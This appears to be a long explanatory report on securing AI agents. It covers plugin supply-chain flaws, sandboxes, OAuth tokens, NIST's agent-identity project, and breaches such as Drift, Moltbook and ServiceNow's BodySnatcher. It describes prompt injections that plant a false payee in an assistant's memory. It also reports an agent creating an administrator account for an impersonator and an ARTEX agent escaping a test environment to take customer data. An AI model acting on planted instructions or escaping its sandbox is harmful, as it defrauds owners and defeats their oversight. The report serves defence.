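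Existing users were at risk without doing anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default and each update repeated the faulty request. When the marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the attacker's code could reach everyone who already had the plugin. The fault was in the harness, so training the model differently would not have fixed it.

The repair was small: after downloading, the harness has to check which snapshot it has and stop if that differs from the pin. The four vendors responded very differently, according to AIR and to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages.

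| Agent | Response | What the vendor has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The list of changes includes verifying plugin downloads |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by late September | GitHub says its own site blocks branch names that look like hashes |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google has deprecated it and points users to its newer agent, Antigravity |

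GitHub's answer is partly right, because an attacker could use the branch-name method only on a host that allows such names. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) notes that Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow them. But the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*.

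The millions of affected agents in AIR's headline reflect how many people use these programs. Far fewer had a plugin that an attacker could have swapped. To reach users of Claude Code, Codex or Copilot, an attacker needed control of a plugin's repository on a host other than GitHub. AIR argues that this is realistic because it had earlier found 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, whose repositories had come under someone else's control. Those figures again come only from AIR.

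OpenAI's published change confirms that the flaw is real. Attackers had already used postmark-mcp and ClawHub to deliver malicious extensions, so AIR's description of the flaw as the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem is accurate only if "vulnerability" means a bug in the installer.

### When to install updates

Pinning an extension to one version blocks good changes as well as bad ones. If the invoice skill has a security hole, the hole stays open at the studio until someone reviews the corrected version and moves the pin to it. A small company with ten extensions may never do these reviews.

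An easier rule is to wait a few days before installing any update, in the hope that someone else finds any problem first. On October 29, Cursor, a code editor with its own marketplace, offered malicious versions of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Users who waited a day to update would have avoided them. According to Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*, up to 5,000 users may have received code that tried to install a backdoor on their computers.

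Waiting to install updates would not have helped much with the Paperclip skills, which stayed hostile for three weeks. Waiting also delays fixes. Anthropic's release notes did not mention its fix for Plugin4Shell, so an owner who was holding back updates had no reason to install that one early. It probably makes sense to install harness updates quickly and third-party extension updates slowly, since the owner has to trust the company that makes the harness anyway.

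### Removing an extension that is already installed

Deleting a malicious extension from a marketplace stops new installs from it but doesn't remove the copies already on people's computers. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted the package from npm after Koi asked about it, but installed copies kept forwarding email. Vercel and Microsoft acted within hours, but users still had to remove the skills by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Copies may also remain in other catalogues and repositories that had picked them up.

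Google can remotely disable a malicious Chrome extension on every computer that has it. An agent's harness could do much the same by recording the hash of each extension it installs, downloading a list of withdrawn hashes from the marketplace every day, and refusing to load any extension whose hash is on the list.

Such a list would catch only exact copies, because adding a space to the file changes its hash. It would also give the marketplace power over tools that people depend on. If ClawHub withdrew the invoice skill by mistake on the day the rent was due, the studio would have to pay by hand. That seems an acceptable risk for most owners, particularly if the harness shows what it has blocked and lets them override it.

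Some companies already buy tools for tracing and withdrawing extensions. AIR says its product can find every agent that depends on an extension and withdraw that extension throughout an organisation. The Hacker News observes that most installed extensions were never reviewed, so organisations first have to find out what is running.

Removal also doesn't undo what the extension has already done. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes malware that adds a command to Claude Code's settings that runs at the start of each session. Deleting the package that installed it leaves the command in place. A hostile skill could similarly leave a false note in memory. Zenity recommends that anyone whose agent ran the Paperclip malware treat the whole computer as compromised and replace every credential it could reach.

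### Declared permissions

Checks on files will miss some attacks, so it matters how much an extension can do once it is running. Unit 42 points out that a skill has all of its agent's authority by default. Under the principle of least privilege, each program should have only the access its task requires, so the studio's invoice skill could not open the folder of client designs.

A permission manifest is a list of what an extension needs, included with the extension. The Agent Skills specification, a common format for skills, has an early form of this in an experimental field. Willison (2025) quotes an example that lists two command-line programs and the ability to read files. According to the specification, support for the field varies between agents. The specification also describes the listed tools as approved in advance, so a harness could use the list to skip asking the owner for approval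 without blocking anything unlisted.

A manifest only limits an extension if the harness enforces it, and even then a list of tools is fairly coarse. A skill that installs Paperclip has a good reason to run commands and download files, and the hostile instructions needed only those same permissions. Similarly, the legitimate and malicious versions of postmark-mcp all needed permission to send email, so that permission wouldn't have distinguished them. A list of permitted destinations would be more useful, but the owner of a design studio could hardly be expected to write one.

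A manifest can also make changes visible. If a new version of the invoice skill requested read access to the whole disk, the harness could hold the update and ask the owner. An attacker would then have to stay within the permissions that the harmless version had requested.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox enforces limits through the operating system. The harness starts a tool or script inside a restricted process, and any program that the script starts gets the same restrictions. The operating system blocks the script from opening files outside the permitted folders. Network traffic goes through a separate program that checks each destination against a list. The model can't override either limit by writing a different command.

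Limits on file access and network access are both necessary. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* cites Anthropic's guidance, which recommends using them together. A script with unrestricted network access can send out anything it can read, and one with unrestricted disk access could change a settings file that another program later runs outside the sandbox.

The Paperclip malware shows roughly how much each limit would help. Of the 127 places it searched on a Mac or Linux computer, 71 were in the user's home folder and 56 were in the current project. A sandbox that let the agent read only the project would have hidden the 71, including the usual locations of cloud and GitHub logins. The other 56 would still have been readable, but a network limit would have stopped the program from sending their contents to an unapproved address. The same limit would also have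 blocked the program's download.

The table compares this with what a properly checked pin would have done in each of the four cases.

| Case | Pin with a working comparison | Sandbox with a list of approved addresses |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Keeps the harmless version | Does not help, because the copies go through Postmark itself |
| Paperclip skills | Keeps the clean version, but only if someone reviewed it before 11 July | Blocks the download and the theft |
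| AIR's test skill | Does not help, because the files never change | Helps only if the owner has not approved the linked site |
| Plugin4Shell | Stops the swap | Limits what the swapped code can reach |

Anthropic introduced a sandbox of this kind for Claude Code in October 2025. The company reported that the sandbox had cut permission requests by 84 percent in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask before each harmless command. The figure is Anthropic's own, but it suggests that a sandbox can save users effort. People may also be more likely to read the requests that remain. OpenAI has tightened Codex as well. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (2026) describes an August release with limits on each session, firmer boundaries around plugins, and permissions that apply only to a single turn of the conversation.

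How much a list of approved addresses interferes with an agent's work depends on how predictable that work is. The studio's invoice skill contacts one mail service and one payment service, so a list of two addresses would hardly ever get in the way. An assistant that researches new suppliers needs to visit sites nobody could have listed in advance. Its owner would have to approve each one, or let the agent read any site and lose much of the protection. Stricter settings also tend to break some ordinary tasks, as Li and colleagues found with the security-focused harness SeClaw.

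Even a well-configured sandbox does little against an extension that misuses access it needs. To stop postmark-mcp, the email service would have had to reject recipients the owner hadn't approved. The studio would then have to confirm each new client's address once, which seems bearable, but a company that writes to hundreds of new people a week would probably turn the rule off.

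## The US standards project on agent identity

When an email or payment service enforces a limit itself, the limit holds even if the agent misbehaves. But the service has only a request and a credential from which to determine which program sent the request, on whose behalf, and how much that person has allowed it to do. Many agents today use credentials that contain none of this information.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that writes technical standards and guidelines. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides so that others can copy them. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that the centre take on such a project for AI agents.

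### Questions and scope

The paper by Booth and colleagues is mostly a list of questions for the public. Some concern identification (which agent is this?), authentication (can it prove that?) and authorization (what may it do?). Others are about keeping records that nobody can alter and limiting the damage after a prompt injection. One hard question is how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. Another is what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources into something more sensitive than its user is entitled to see.

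The proposed project covers agents inside organisations, such as office assistants, security tools and agents that write and deploy software. It excludes models without tools and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. Postponing outside agents leaves a large gap for the design studio, because its assistant is an outside agent to the payment service.

Booth and colleagues list these standards as candidates:

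| Standard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to outside tools, and relies on OAuth for permissions |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password |
| OpenID Connect | Adds a standard way to confirm who has logged in |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running programs their own cryptographic identities |
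| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decides access from the attributes of users and resources |

All but MCP are older than the current wave of agents.

### Bad habits in the responses

NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said the paper drew about 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes the problems raised in these comments and in talks with companies. People share their own passwords with agents. Developers give agents API keys, which are fixed strings that may work for years and often sit unprotected in settings files and logs. Agents get far more access than their tasks need, and those on a laptop often run under the user's own account.

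The post also warns against asking a person to approve everything. Attackers sometimes send someone login prompts until the person approves one to make the prompts stop, and an agent that constantly asks for permission similarly trains its user to click "allow".

None of this is specific to AI, as NIST says. Security engineers have spent decades trying to stop people from sharing passwords and leaving keys in files. These mistakes do more damage with agents because agents act faster than people and may try several routes to a goal, including any forgotten credential they find.

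### How an agent gets a limited token

With OAuth, the studio's owner could connect the assistant to the payment service like this:

1. The harness sends the owner's browser to the payment service with a request for certain permissions.
2. The owner logs in on the service's own page, so the assistant never receives the password.
3. The page shows which program is asking and what it wants to do, and the owner agrees.
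4. The service sends the browser back with a one-time code, and the harness exchanges the code for a token.
5. The harness attaches the token to each payment request, and the service checks it before paying.

A well-limited token for the studio would hold roughly this information:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The payment service |
| Person | The studio's owner |
| Agent | The studio's assistant |
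| Recipient | The payment service only |
| Purpose | Paying supplier invoices of up to €500 each |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue |

The service signs the token, so changing €500 to €50,000 would invalidate the signature. Unlike the €500 rule in the persona file, this limit holds whatever the model outputs. Each service also rejects tokens whose recipient field names a different service, so a calendar service would reject this payment token.

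In practice, many tokens carry only a general permission such as "payments", with no amount or payee. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request a more exact permission, such as paying €240 to one account, but the payment service has to support the extension.

The agent's access may continue after an access token reaches its ten-minute limit, because the harness often also receives a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking the owner again. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, calls a refresh token kept beside the agent "a long-lived secret by another name" in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026).

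### Whose name is on the request

There are three common arrangements, and they give the payment service very different information.

| Arrangement | What the service can verify | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the owner's login | The request came with the owner's login | Whether the owner or the agent sent it |
| The agent has its own account | The request came with the assistant's credential | Who asked for the payment |
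| The agent's token names both | The assistant is acting under authority the owner gave it | Whether the owner wants this particular payment |

An assistant using its owner's login can do everything the owner can, including closing the account. If a €400 payment goes wrong, the service's log lists it as the owner's. The owner can't prove that the assistant made it, and an owner who did make the payment could blame the assistant. The owner would have to change the password and end every open session to cut the assistant off.

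A separate account fixes the log and gives the assistant its own limits, but it creates a new problem if several people use the same assistant. Suppose a junior designer at the studio isn't allowed to make payments but can message the assistant. If the designer asks it to pay an invoice, the payment goes through because the service checks only the assistant's permissions.

A token that names both lets the service apply a stricter rule:

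what the agent may do = what the agent is allowed ∩ what the person is allowed

The symbol ∩ means "only what is in both". If the owner may pay up to €50,000 and the assistant up to €500, the assistant may pay up to €500 for the owner. If the designer may pay nothing, the assistant may pay nothing for the designer.

Thakker would base an agent's identity on whose work it does. An agent that sorts customer-support tickets works for the whole business, so it should have its own account, which can read the queue but change only labels and routing. An agent that does a task for one person should carry that person's identity as well as its own. Thakker rules out borrowed logins. That seems right for companies, but consumers often have no other choice, since many services offer no separate login for an agent. NIST therefore argues that the secure option must also be the easy one.

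### Tying the token to a program

An ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy, like a banknote. Several additions make it harder to misuse.

Workload identity gives a running program its own credential. With SPIFFE, software on the computer checks facts about the program, such as which user account started it, and issues it a short-lived certificate. The program can then prove its identity without a stored password. These checks normally cover the program but not the agent's memory, so an assistant with a false bank account in its notes gets the same certificate as before. The industry group Kantara calls a related problem "identity drift". Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes this as an agent's capabilities changing while the trust placed in it stays the same, as would happen if the studio installed a new skill.

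Proof of possession ties a token to a private key. Under a standard called DPoP, the harness creates a key pair, and the token includes a fingerprint of the public key. The harness then signs each request with the private key, and the signature covers the request's address and time. A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign new requests without the private key. Malware on the studio's computer might still get the key. DPoP also doesn't stop a manipulated assistant, because the assistant's own harness signs its requests.

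Token exchange is for agents that pass work to other agents. Suppose the studio's assistant asks a bookkeeping agent to check the invoices. The assistant presents its own token to the server that issues tokens and gets a new one for the bookkeeping agent. The new token only allows reading invoices, whereas the assistant's own token would also let the bookkeeping agent make payments. The new token also records that the bookkeeping agent is working for the assistant and the owner.

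The exchange standard can record the whole chain, but it doesn't require each token to be narrower than the last. The issuing server has to enforce that. Transaction Tokens, a newer proposal, would carry the original request and its limits from one service to the next. WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, warns anyone whose system needs deep chains of agents to "expect to pioneer".

### Revoking access

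The owner may want to revoke the assistant's access before its token expires. How quickly this takes effect depends on how the service checks tokens. If the service checks with the issuer on every request, revocation takes effect immediately, but each payment needs this extra step. If it checks only the signature and expiry time, a revoked token keeps working until it expires.

Suppose a token lasts ten minutes and the owner notices a problem after three. A service that doesn't check with the issuer would accept the token for another seven minutes. In that time, an agent making one €500 payment every second could send 420 payments, or €210,000. A person could hardly make a tenth as many. So the token or the account needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment.

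Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others called for agent identities with unique credentials, narrow permissions and very fast revocation in their responses to a separate NIST request on agent security, according to a summary by the Technology Policy Institute (2026). Even with fast revocation, somebody has to notice the problem and know which credentials to revoke. Kantara's list of risks includes credentials that were not removed when an agent was retired.

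### Does OAuth fit agents?

OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012. A typical use was giving a photo-printing site access to someone's online album. The album's operator usually knew the site in advance, and the site's code determined what it would do with the photos. The owner of the photos could understand the request and approve it once.

An agent breaks most of these assumptions. The model's output determines how the studio's assistant uses the payment service, so a consent page can describe what the assistant is able to do but not what it will do. The assistant may find an MCP server during a task and need access to a service that neither it nor the owner has used before. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that an agent may run for only minutes, act for several people within one task and pass work to subagents. Kantara points out that anyone can create an agent without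 a standard process for issuing its credentials, and can then copy it many times.

The owner must therefore choose between broad permissions, which let the assistant work without interruption but give an attacker more to misuse, and narrow permissions, which mean constant requests for approval.

Aegis Labs (2026) concludes from such problems that agents are a third kind of actor, neither people nor ordinary programs, and need their own authorization model. Its response to NIST promotes specifications that Aegis Labs wrote.

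The opposing view is that the necessary standards already exist and people have to combine them. For the studio, SPIFFE could identify the assistant, OAuth could record the owner's consent, Rich Authorization Requests could set the amount and payee, and DPoP could stop anyone from using a stolen token. NIST takes roughly this position in its August post, though it expects the standards to evolve. Galluzzo said that more respondents wanted to develop existing standards than to replace them. The Technology Policy Institute similarly found a consensus in the filings to the separate request that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

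For a task like paying invoices, the defenders of existing standards have the better argument. The owner knows roughly who will be paid and how much, so the limits are easy to write down. Limits are harder to set for a request such as "organise a party for our clients", because nobody knows in advance which venues the assistant will contact or what deposits they will want. A new token format could express the limits more precisely, but somebody would still have to decide what they are.

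One partial solution is for the agent to submit a plan that the owner approves as a whole. NIST mentions work by model providers on such "flight plans", which should reduce interruptions. The owner could approve three venues and a budget of €2,000, and the harness would ask again only if the assistant tried to go beyond those limits.

### New tokens and verifiable credentials

Several proposals extend OAuth instead of replacing it. One, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, uses a company's existing login system to confirm an employee's identity to another service, which then issues a token to the employee's agent. The company can set the rules in one place, and the employee doesn't have to go through a consent page for every service. Another, WIMSE, is meant to make workload identities usable across different systems. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking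 at agent credentials tied to users' identities, but NIST describes this work as early.

Verifiable credentials are a larger change. These are signed digital statements that the holder can show to anyone. The studio could give its assistant a credential stating that it may order up to €300 of paper for the studio until Friday. A paper supplier that had never dealt with the studio could check the signature without contacting the studio or sharing a login system with it. The assistant would also have to prove that it held the matching private key, so a copy of the credential would be useless without the key.

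Biometric Update's *AI agents change the identity security question* describes a white paper by Indicio, a company that works on such credentials. Indicio argues that a service should trust an agent only if the agent is cryptographically tied to a real person or organisation, is authorized to take the particular action, and has the consent of whoever it represents.

Verifiable credentials suit dealings between strangers, where OAuth is weakest. But the supplier would still need someone it trusts, such as a bank or a company registry, to confirm that the signing key belongs to a real studio. The supplier would also have to check whether the studio had withdrawn the credential since signing it. Verifiable credentials add much less inside one company, which already has a login system that everyone trusts.

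The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes requiring agents to hold a certificate of safe behaviour, linked to insurance, before they may act in sensitive settings. Such a certificate would go out of date, as a marketplace's check of a skill does. It would have to lapse whenever the agent's memory or extensions changed, and memory can change several times a day.

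### What NIST has produced so far

NIST has published a good deal of advice since February. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out principles for agent identity. Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

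There are ten tenets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should intervene when the stakes are higher. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST admits that current standards and products do not fully meet every tenet.

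The centre has also expanded its plans and will look at consumer uses as well as company ones, according to Galluzzo, so agents like the studio's may be covered after all. NIST intends to test the tenets in demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with example systems and instructions for building them.

That guide does not exist yet. In mid-November, the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments", although the centre had released a summary of the responses. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use instead of "AI".) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November, also describes the demonstration project as "planned".

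Nine months after the concept paper, NIST has a well-informed list of what agent identity systems should do but has not published a test of a system that does it. The pace is partly due to the state of the field. Galluzzo said standards are normally much more mature when the centre begins this kind of work. The guide will be voluntary, so it will help only if the companies that run payment, email and other services choose to follow it.

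### A valid token and a false account number

Suppose all of this works. The studio's assistant has its own identity, a token that names both it and the owner, and a private key that nobody has stolen. But a fraudster's email gave it a false account number for the printer, which it saved, and it now requests a payment of €480 to that account.

The payment service confirms that the assistant's key signed the request, the token hasn't expired, the owner authorised the assistant to pay suppliers, and €480 is below the limit. All of these checks are correct, but the money still goes to the fraudster.

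Authentication establishes who is making a request, and here that was never in doubt. Thakker makes the same point about proxies, programs that hold an agent's credentials and attach them to its requests. A proxy keeps the agent from leaking a key, but if it attaches the key to any request the agent makes, a hijacked agent can do as much damage as before. Biometric Update reports NIST's view that stopping this kind of misuse takes several controls together, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

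A narrower grant of authority would have helped the studio. If the token had listed the printer's existing account, the service would have rejected the new one. SpruceID, a company that builds digital identity software, calls such a limit a capability boundary and argues that it restricts what an agent can do even after a successful prompt injection. The drawback is that the owner must update the list whenever a supplier really does change banks.

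The service could also ask the owner to approve payments to a new account. It would have to ask through its own app and show the account number there, because a manipulated assistant might describe the payment as routine. It would then need to verify that the owner was answering. Persona (2026), an identity-verification company, points out that an agent can pass all three classic kinds of login check if its user has delegated them. iProov, which sells face recognition, therefore proposes a live face check before important actions, according to Biometric Update. That would prove that the owner was present, but not that the owner had checked the account number against an old invoice.

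One part of NIST's proposal could address the cause more directly. Booth and colleagues want to track where an agent's data came from and use that record when deciding what the agent may do. The harness could then hold any payment to an account number that came only from an email, much as the labelling system of Zhan and colleagues holds back actions based on claims the user never endorsed. The payment service could not do this alone because it has no access to the email.

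Good identity records would still be useful after the payment. Kotz, writing for two industry coalitions that sent comments to NIST, argues that organisations must be able to reconstruct what happened and distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. The studio's log would show when the assistant sent the €480 and that it did so under the owner's authority. The owner could then revoke the token and look for the false note, but would have to ask the bank about the money.

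## Breaches through the credentials of agents and their integrations

The studio lost its €480 because a manipulated assistant used a valid token. An attacker who steals the token, or finds a way around the check on it, doesn't have to manipulate the assistant. In August 2025, an attacker stole tokens held by Drift, a chat agent. In early 2026, security researchers published similar weaknesses in Moltbook, a social network for agents, and in ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use for IT support and other internal work. The researchers reported no thefts through either.

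### Salesloft Drift

Companies put Drift on their websites to chat with visitors. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of customers and sales. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for these connections, so anyone who got into its systems could reach the data of hundreds of companies.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker first had access to the company's GitHub account, from March to June 2025, and downloaded code from several repositories. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found that the attacker had searched for secrets using personal access tokens, which stand in for a developer's password. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon cloud servers and took the customers' tokens.

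Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used those tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the main aim was to collect more credentials. The attacker searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens for Drift's email connection to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

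In August, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to a later report from The Hacker News (2025). One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, found 104 of its own API tokens in the data stolen from its customer support system. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any.

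Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue in Drift, as PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Says Support Case Data Compromised by Breach of Salesloft’s Drift* reports. That day, 12 days after the first known theft, it worked with Salesforce to revoke every active Drift token. Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August, six days after the attacker had finished taking its data, according to The Record. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe, but by 28 August Google was advising all Drift customers to treat every connected token as compromised.

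Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on the 16th. In between, Salesloft replaced credentials, shortened login sessions for internal systems and cut privileges. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

The theft did not involve Drift's language model. Stealing the same tokens from an ordinary appointment-booking program would have exposed the same data. But agents tend to make this kind of theft more damaging, because an agent becomes more useful with each system it can reach, so its maker ends up holding more of its customers' credentials.

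### Moltbook

Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and comment, became famous within days at the end of January 2026. Okta's *Agents run amok* explains that each agent got an API key when it registered, and that anyone with that key could post as the agent. The founder said AI had written all the site's code.

The site kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service. Pages that use Supabase often contain a key that any visitor can find. This is normally harmless because the key only identifies the project, while rules in the database, known as row-level security, determine what each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave anyone access to the whole database. The security company Wiz describes in *Hacking Moltbook* how it found the problem within minutes of looking.

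The database contained API keys for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included keys for OpenAI's service. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and the site had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Fortune (2026) published the main figures, which came from Wiz, on 2 February. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found that the same rules were missing.

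Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook's first fix, 83 minutes later, stopped outsiders from reading the agents' keys, but Wiz could still edit anyone's posts. Moltbook closed the last hole at 01:00, less than three hours after the report. Closing a database doesn't disable keys that someone has already copied, so the site also has to issue new ones.

Leaving a database open is one of the most common mistakes in web security, but it was worse on Moltbook because the site's readers were agents. An outsider could have put a prompt injection into a popular post, and thousands of agents might have read it, some with access to their owners' email or files.

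### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, answers employees' requests, such as for a new laptop. Employees can also message it from outside programs such as Slack, in which case ServiceNow has to check that the program is genuine and identify the employee.

Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that both checks were weak for the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. Each program authenticated with a fixed secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. The system identified the employee by email address alone. A stranger who knew the shared secret and an administrator's email address could send messages as that administrator, without a password or a second login step.

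According to AppOmni, this would have been a fairly minor problem on its own. The older chatbot could only follow paths its developers had defined, and the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. But the same route could start AI agents, including ones a company had never made available in any chat. One agent that ServiceNow supplied with the product could create records in any table, including the tables of users and their roles. In his test, Costello impersonated an administrator and asked this agent for a new account with full administrator rights, and the agent created one.

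The agent asked for confirmation before each step, but it asked the supposed administrator, so the attacker could approve the step. An attacker writing in an OpenClaw owner's chat could do the same.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and gave the fix to customers who host their own, according to The Hacker News (2026). ServiceNow also changed the shared secret and removed the powerful agent. The flaw became public on 12 January 2026, the date on MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026). ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, so TechInformed objects to calling it a breach.

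AppOmni does not say how many companies were vulnerable. It says nearly half of its customers in the Fortune 100 use the two affected applications, but some of them may have had versions or settings that weren't at risk. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, in a post that promotes its own product for protecting ServiceNow agents. That claim is hard to test, but the agent clearly made this flaw much worse, because it let an attacker who could send messages under a false name take control of the whole system.

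### What would have stopped them

No single control would have stopped all three.

| Control | Drift | Moltbook | BodySnatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Only if the refresh tokens also expired quickly | No, because outsiders could read each new token | Only if each customer also had a different secret |
| Tying the token to one machine | Very probably | Stops the use of copied keys, but not the editing of posts | Yes, if each customer registers its own machines |
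| Narrower scope | Reduces what the attacker could take | No | Leaves only false messages |
| Proof of ownership | No | Stops mass registration, but not takeovers | Yes |

The credentials stolen in the Drift breach included refresh tokens, so even if Salesforce had limited access tokens to ten minutes, the attacker could have kept renewing them for the whole ten days.

Checking where requests came from would have worked better. Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of internet addresses. Larsen and colleagues list 20 addresses that the attacker used, and 18 of them belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If customers' systems had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses, the requests sent through Tor would have failed. The list of allowed addresses would have to be exact, though, because one of the attacker's other two addresses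 was in Amazon's cloud, where Drift also ran. An attacker could still have sent requests from inside Drift's servers, but Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing that.

Tokens tied to a private key would have given similar protection, but only if Salesloft had kept the keys where the intruder couldn't copy them.

Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage. The attacker's published queries covered users, customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. A sales chat agent probably doesn't need to read thousands of old support cases, where customers tend to paste passwords and keys. Limits of this kind worked for Google Workspace, where the attacker could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift.

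The obvious remedy for Moltbook was to add the missing database rules. The site could also have stored only a hash of each agent's key. It could still have checked a key by hashing it and comparing the result, but an outsider who read the database would have found only hashes, which nobody can use to log in. Hashing would not have been enough by itself, because outsiders could also write to the database and might have replaced a hash with one of their own.

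Moltbook also needed some proof at registration of who was behind each agent, at least to stop one person from registering a million. But the open database would still have exposed the keys of real owners who passed that check. The same open table also contained the codes that Moltbook used for claiming an agent.

Costello argues that requiring a second login step to prove account ownership when someone first links an outside identity to an employee's account would have stopped the impersonation in BodySnatcher. A token that names both the agent and the person it works for makes it possible to limit the agent to that person's permissions. This limit would not have helped, because the attacker could choose to impersonate an administrator, who is allowed to do almost anything.

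### Five minutes from search to theft

The Drift attacker had ten days to export data. A more recent case suggests attackers now need far less time. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets and then broke into the organisations those secrets belonged to. ARTEX is a free program that tests a network's defences by attacking it. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps.

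Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an agent found an application's secret on GitHub and used it to sign in to the owner's Microsoft cloud account. Five minutes after it began searching, the agent was pulling data from Azure Key Vault, a store for passwords and keys. Some requests failed because they were written for the wrong version of the service, but the agent corrected the problem and got in about 28 seconds later.

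Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five-minute figure comes from one case and is not an average. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* adds that a later Microsoft report attributes the case to agentic software in general and doesn't name ARTEX. In another attack that did involve ARTEX, a group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state took just under three hours to go from choosing targets to gaining privileged access.

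The techniques were already known. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), Microsoft says ARTEX uses common tools and is noisy by default, sending bursts of varied requests that stand out in logs. But this helps defenders only if a person or program is watching the logs and can act within minutes. The login-software company WorkOS confirmed in November that a researcher's ARTEX agent had escaped a test environment and taken customer data from one of its internal applications. The company admitted it had been slow to notice, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

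GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, tested how well such an agent finds credentials. It hid nine in a simulated code repository and ran a version of ARTEX without a dedicated secret scanner on it. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It started looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the instructions didn't mention credentials. The model refused to use the credentials it found, so the base model's safeguards gave some protection. That protection is limited because ARTEX works with any model and the attacker chooses which one.

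### Long-lived keys

Suppose the studio's owner backs up the assistant's whole folder to a public GitHub repository, with the payment token still in a settings file, and deletes the file the next day. Git keeps every earlier version, so anyone can still find the token in the history and use it until the owner revokes it. In GitGuardian's test, the agent recovered an Amazon key that had been deleted one version after it was added.

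Many owners never revoke leaked secrets. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. More than 64 percent of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The company profits from concern about leaks, but it got the second figure by retesting the secrets.

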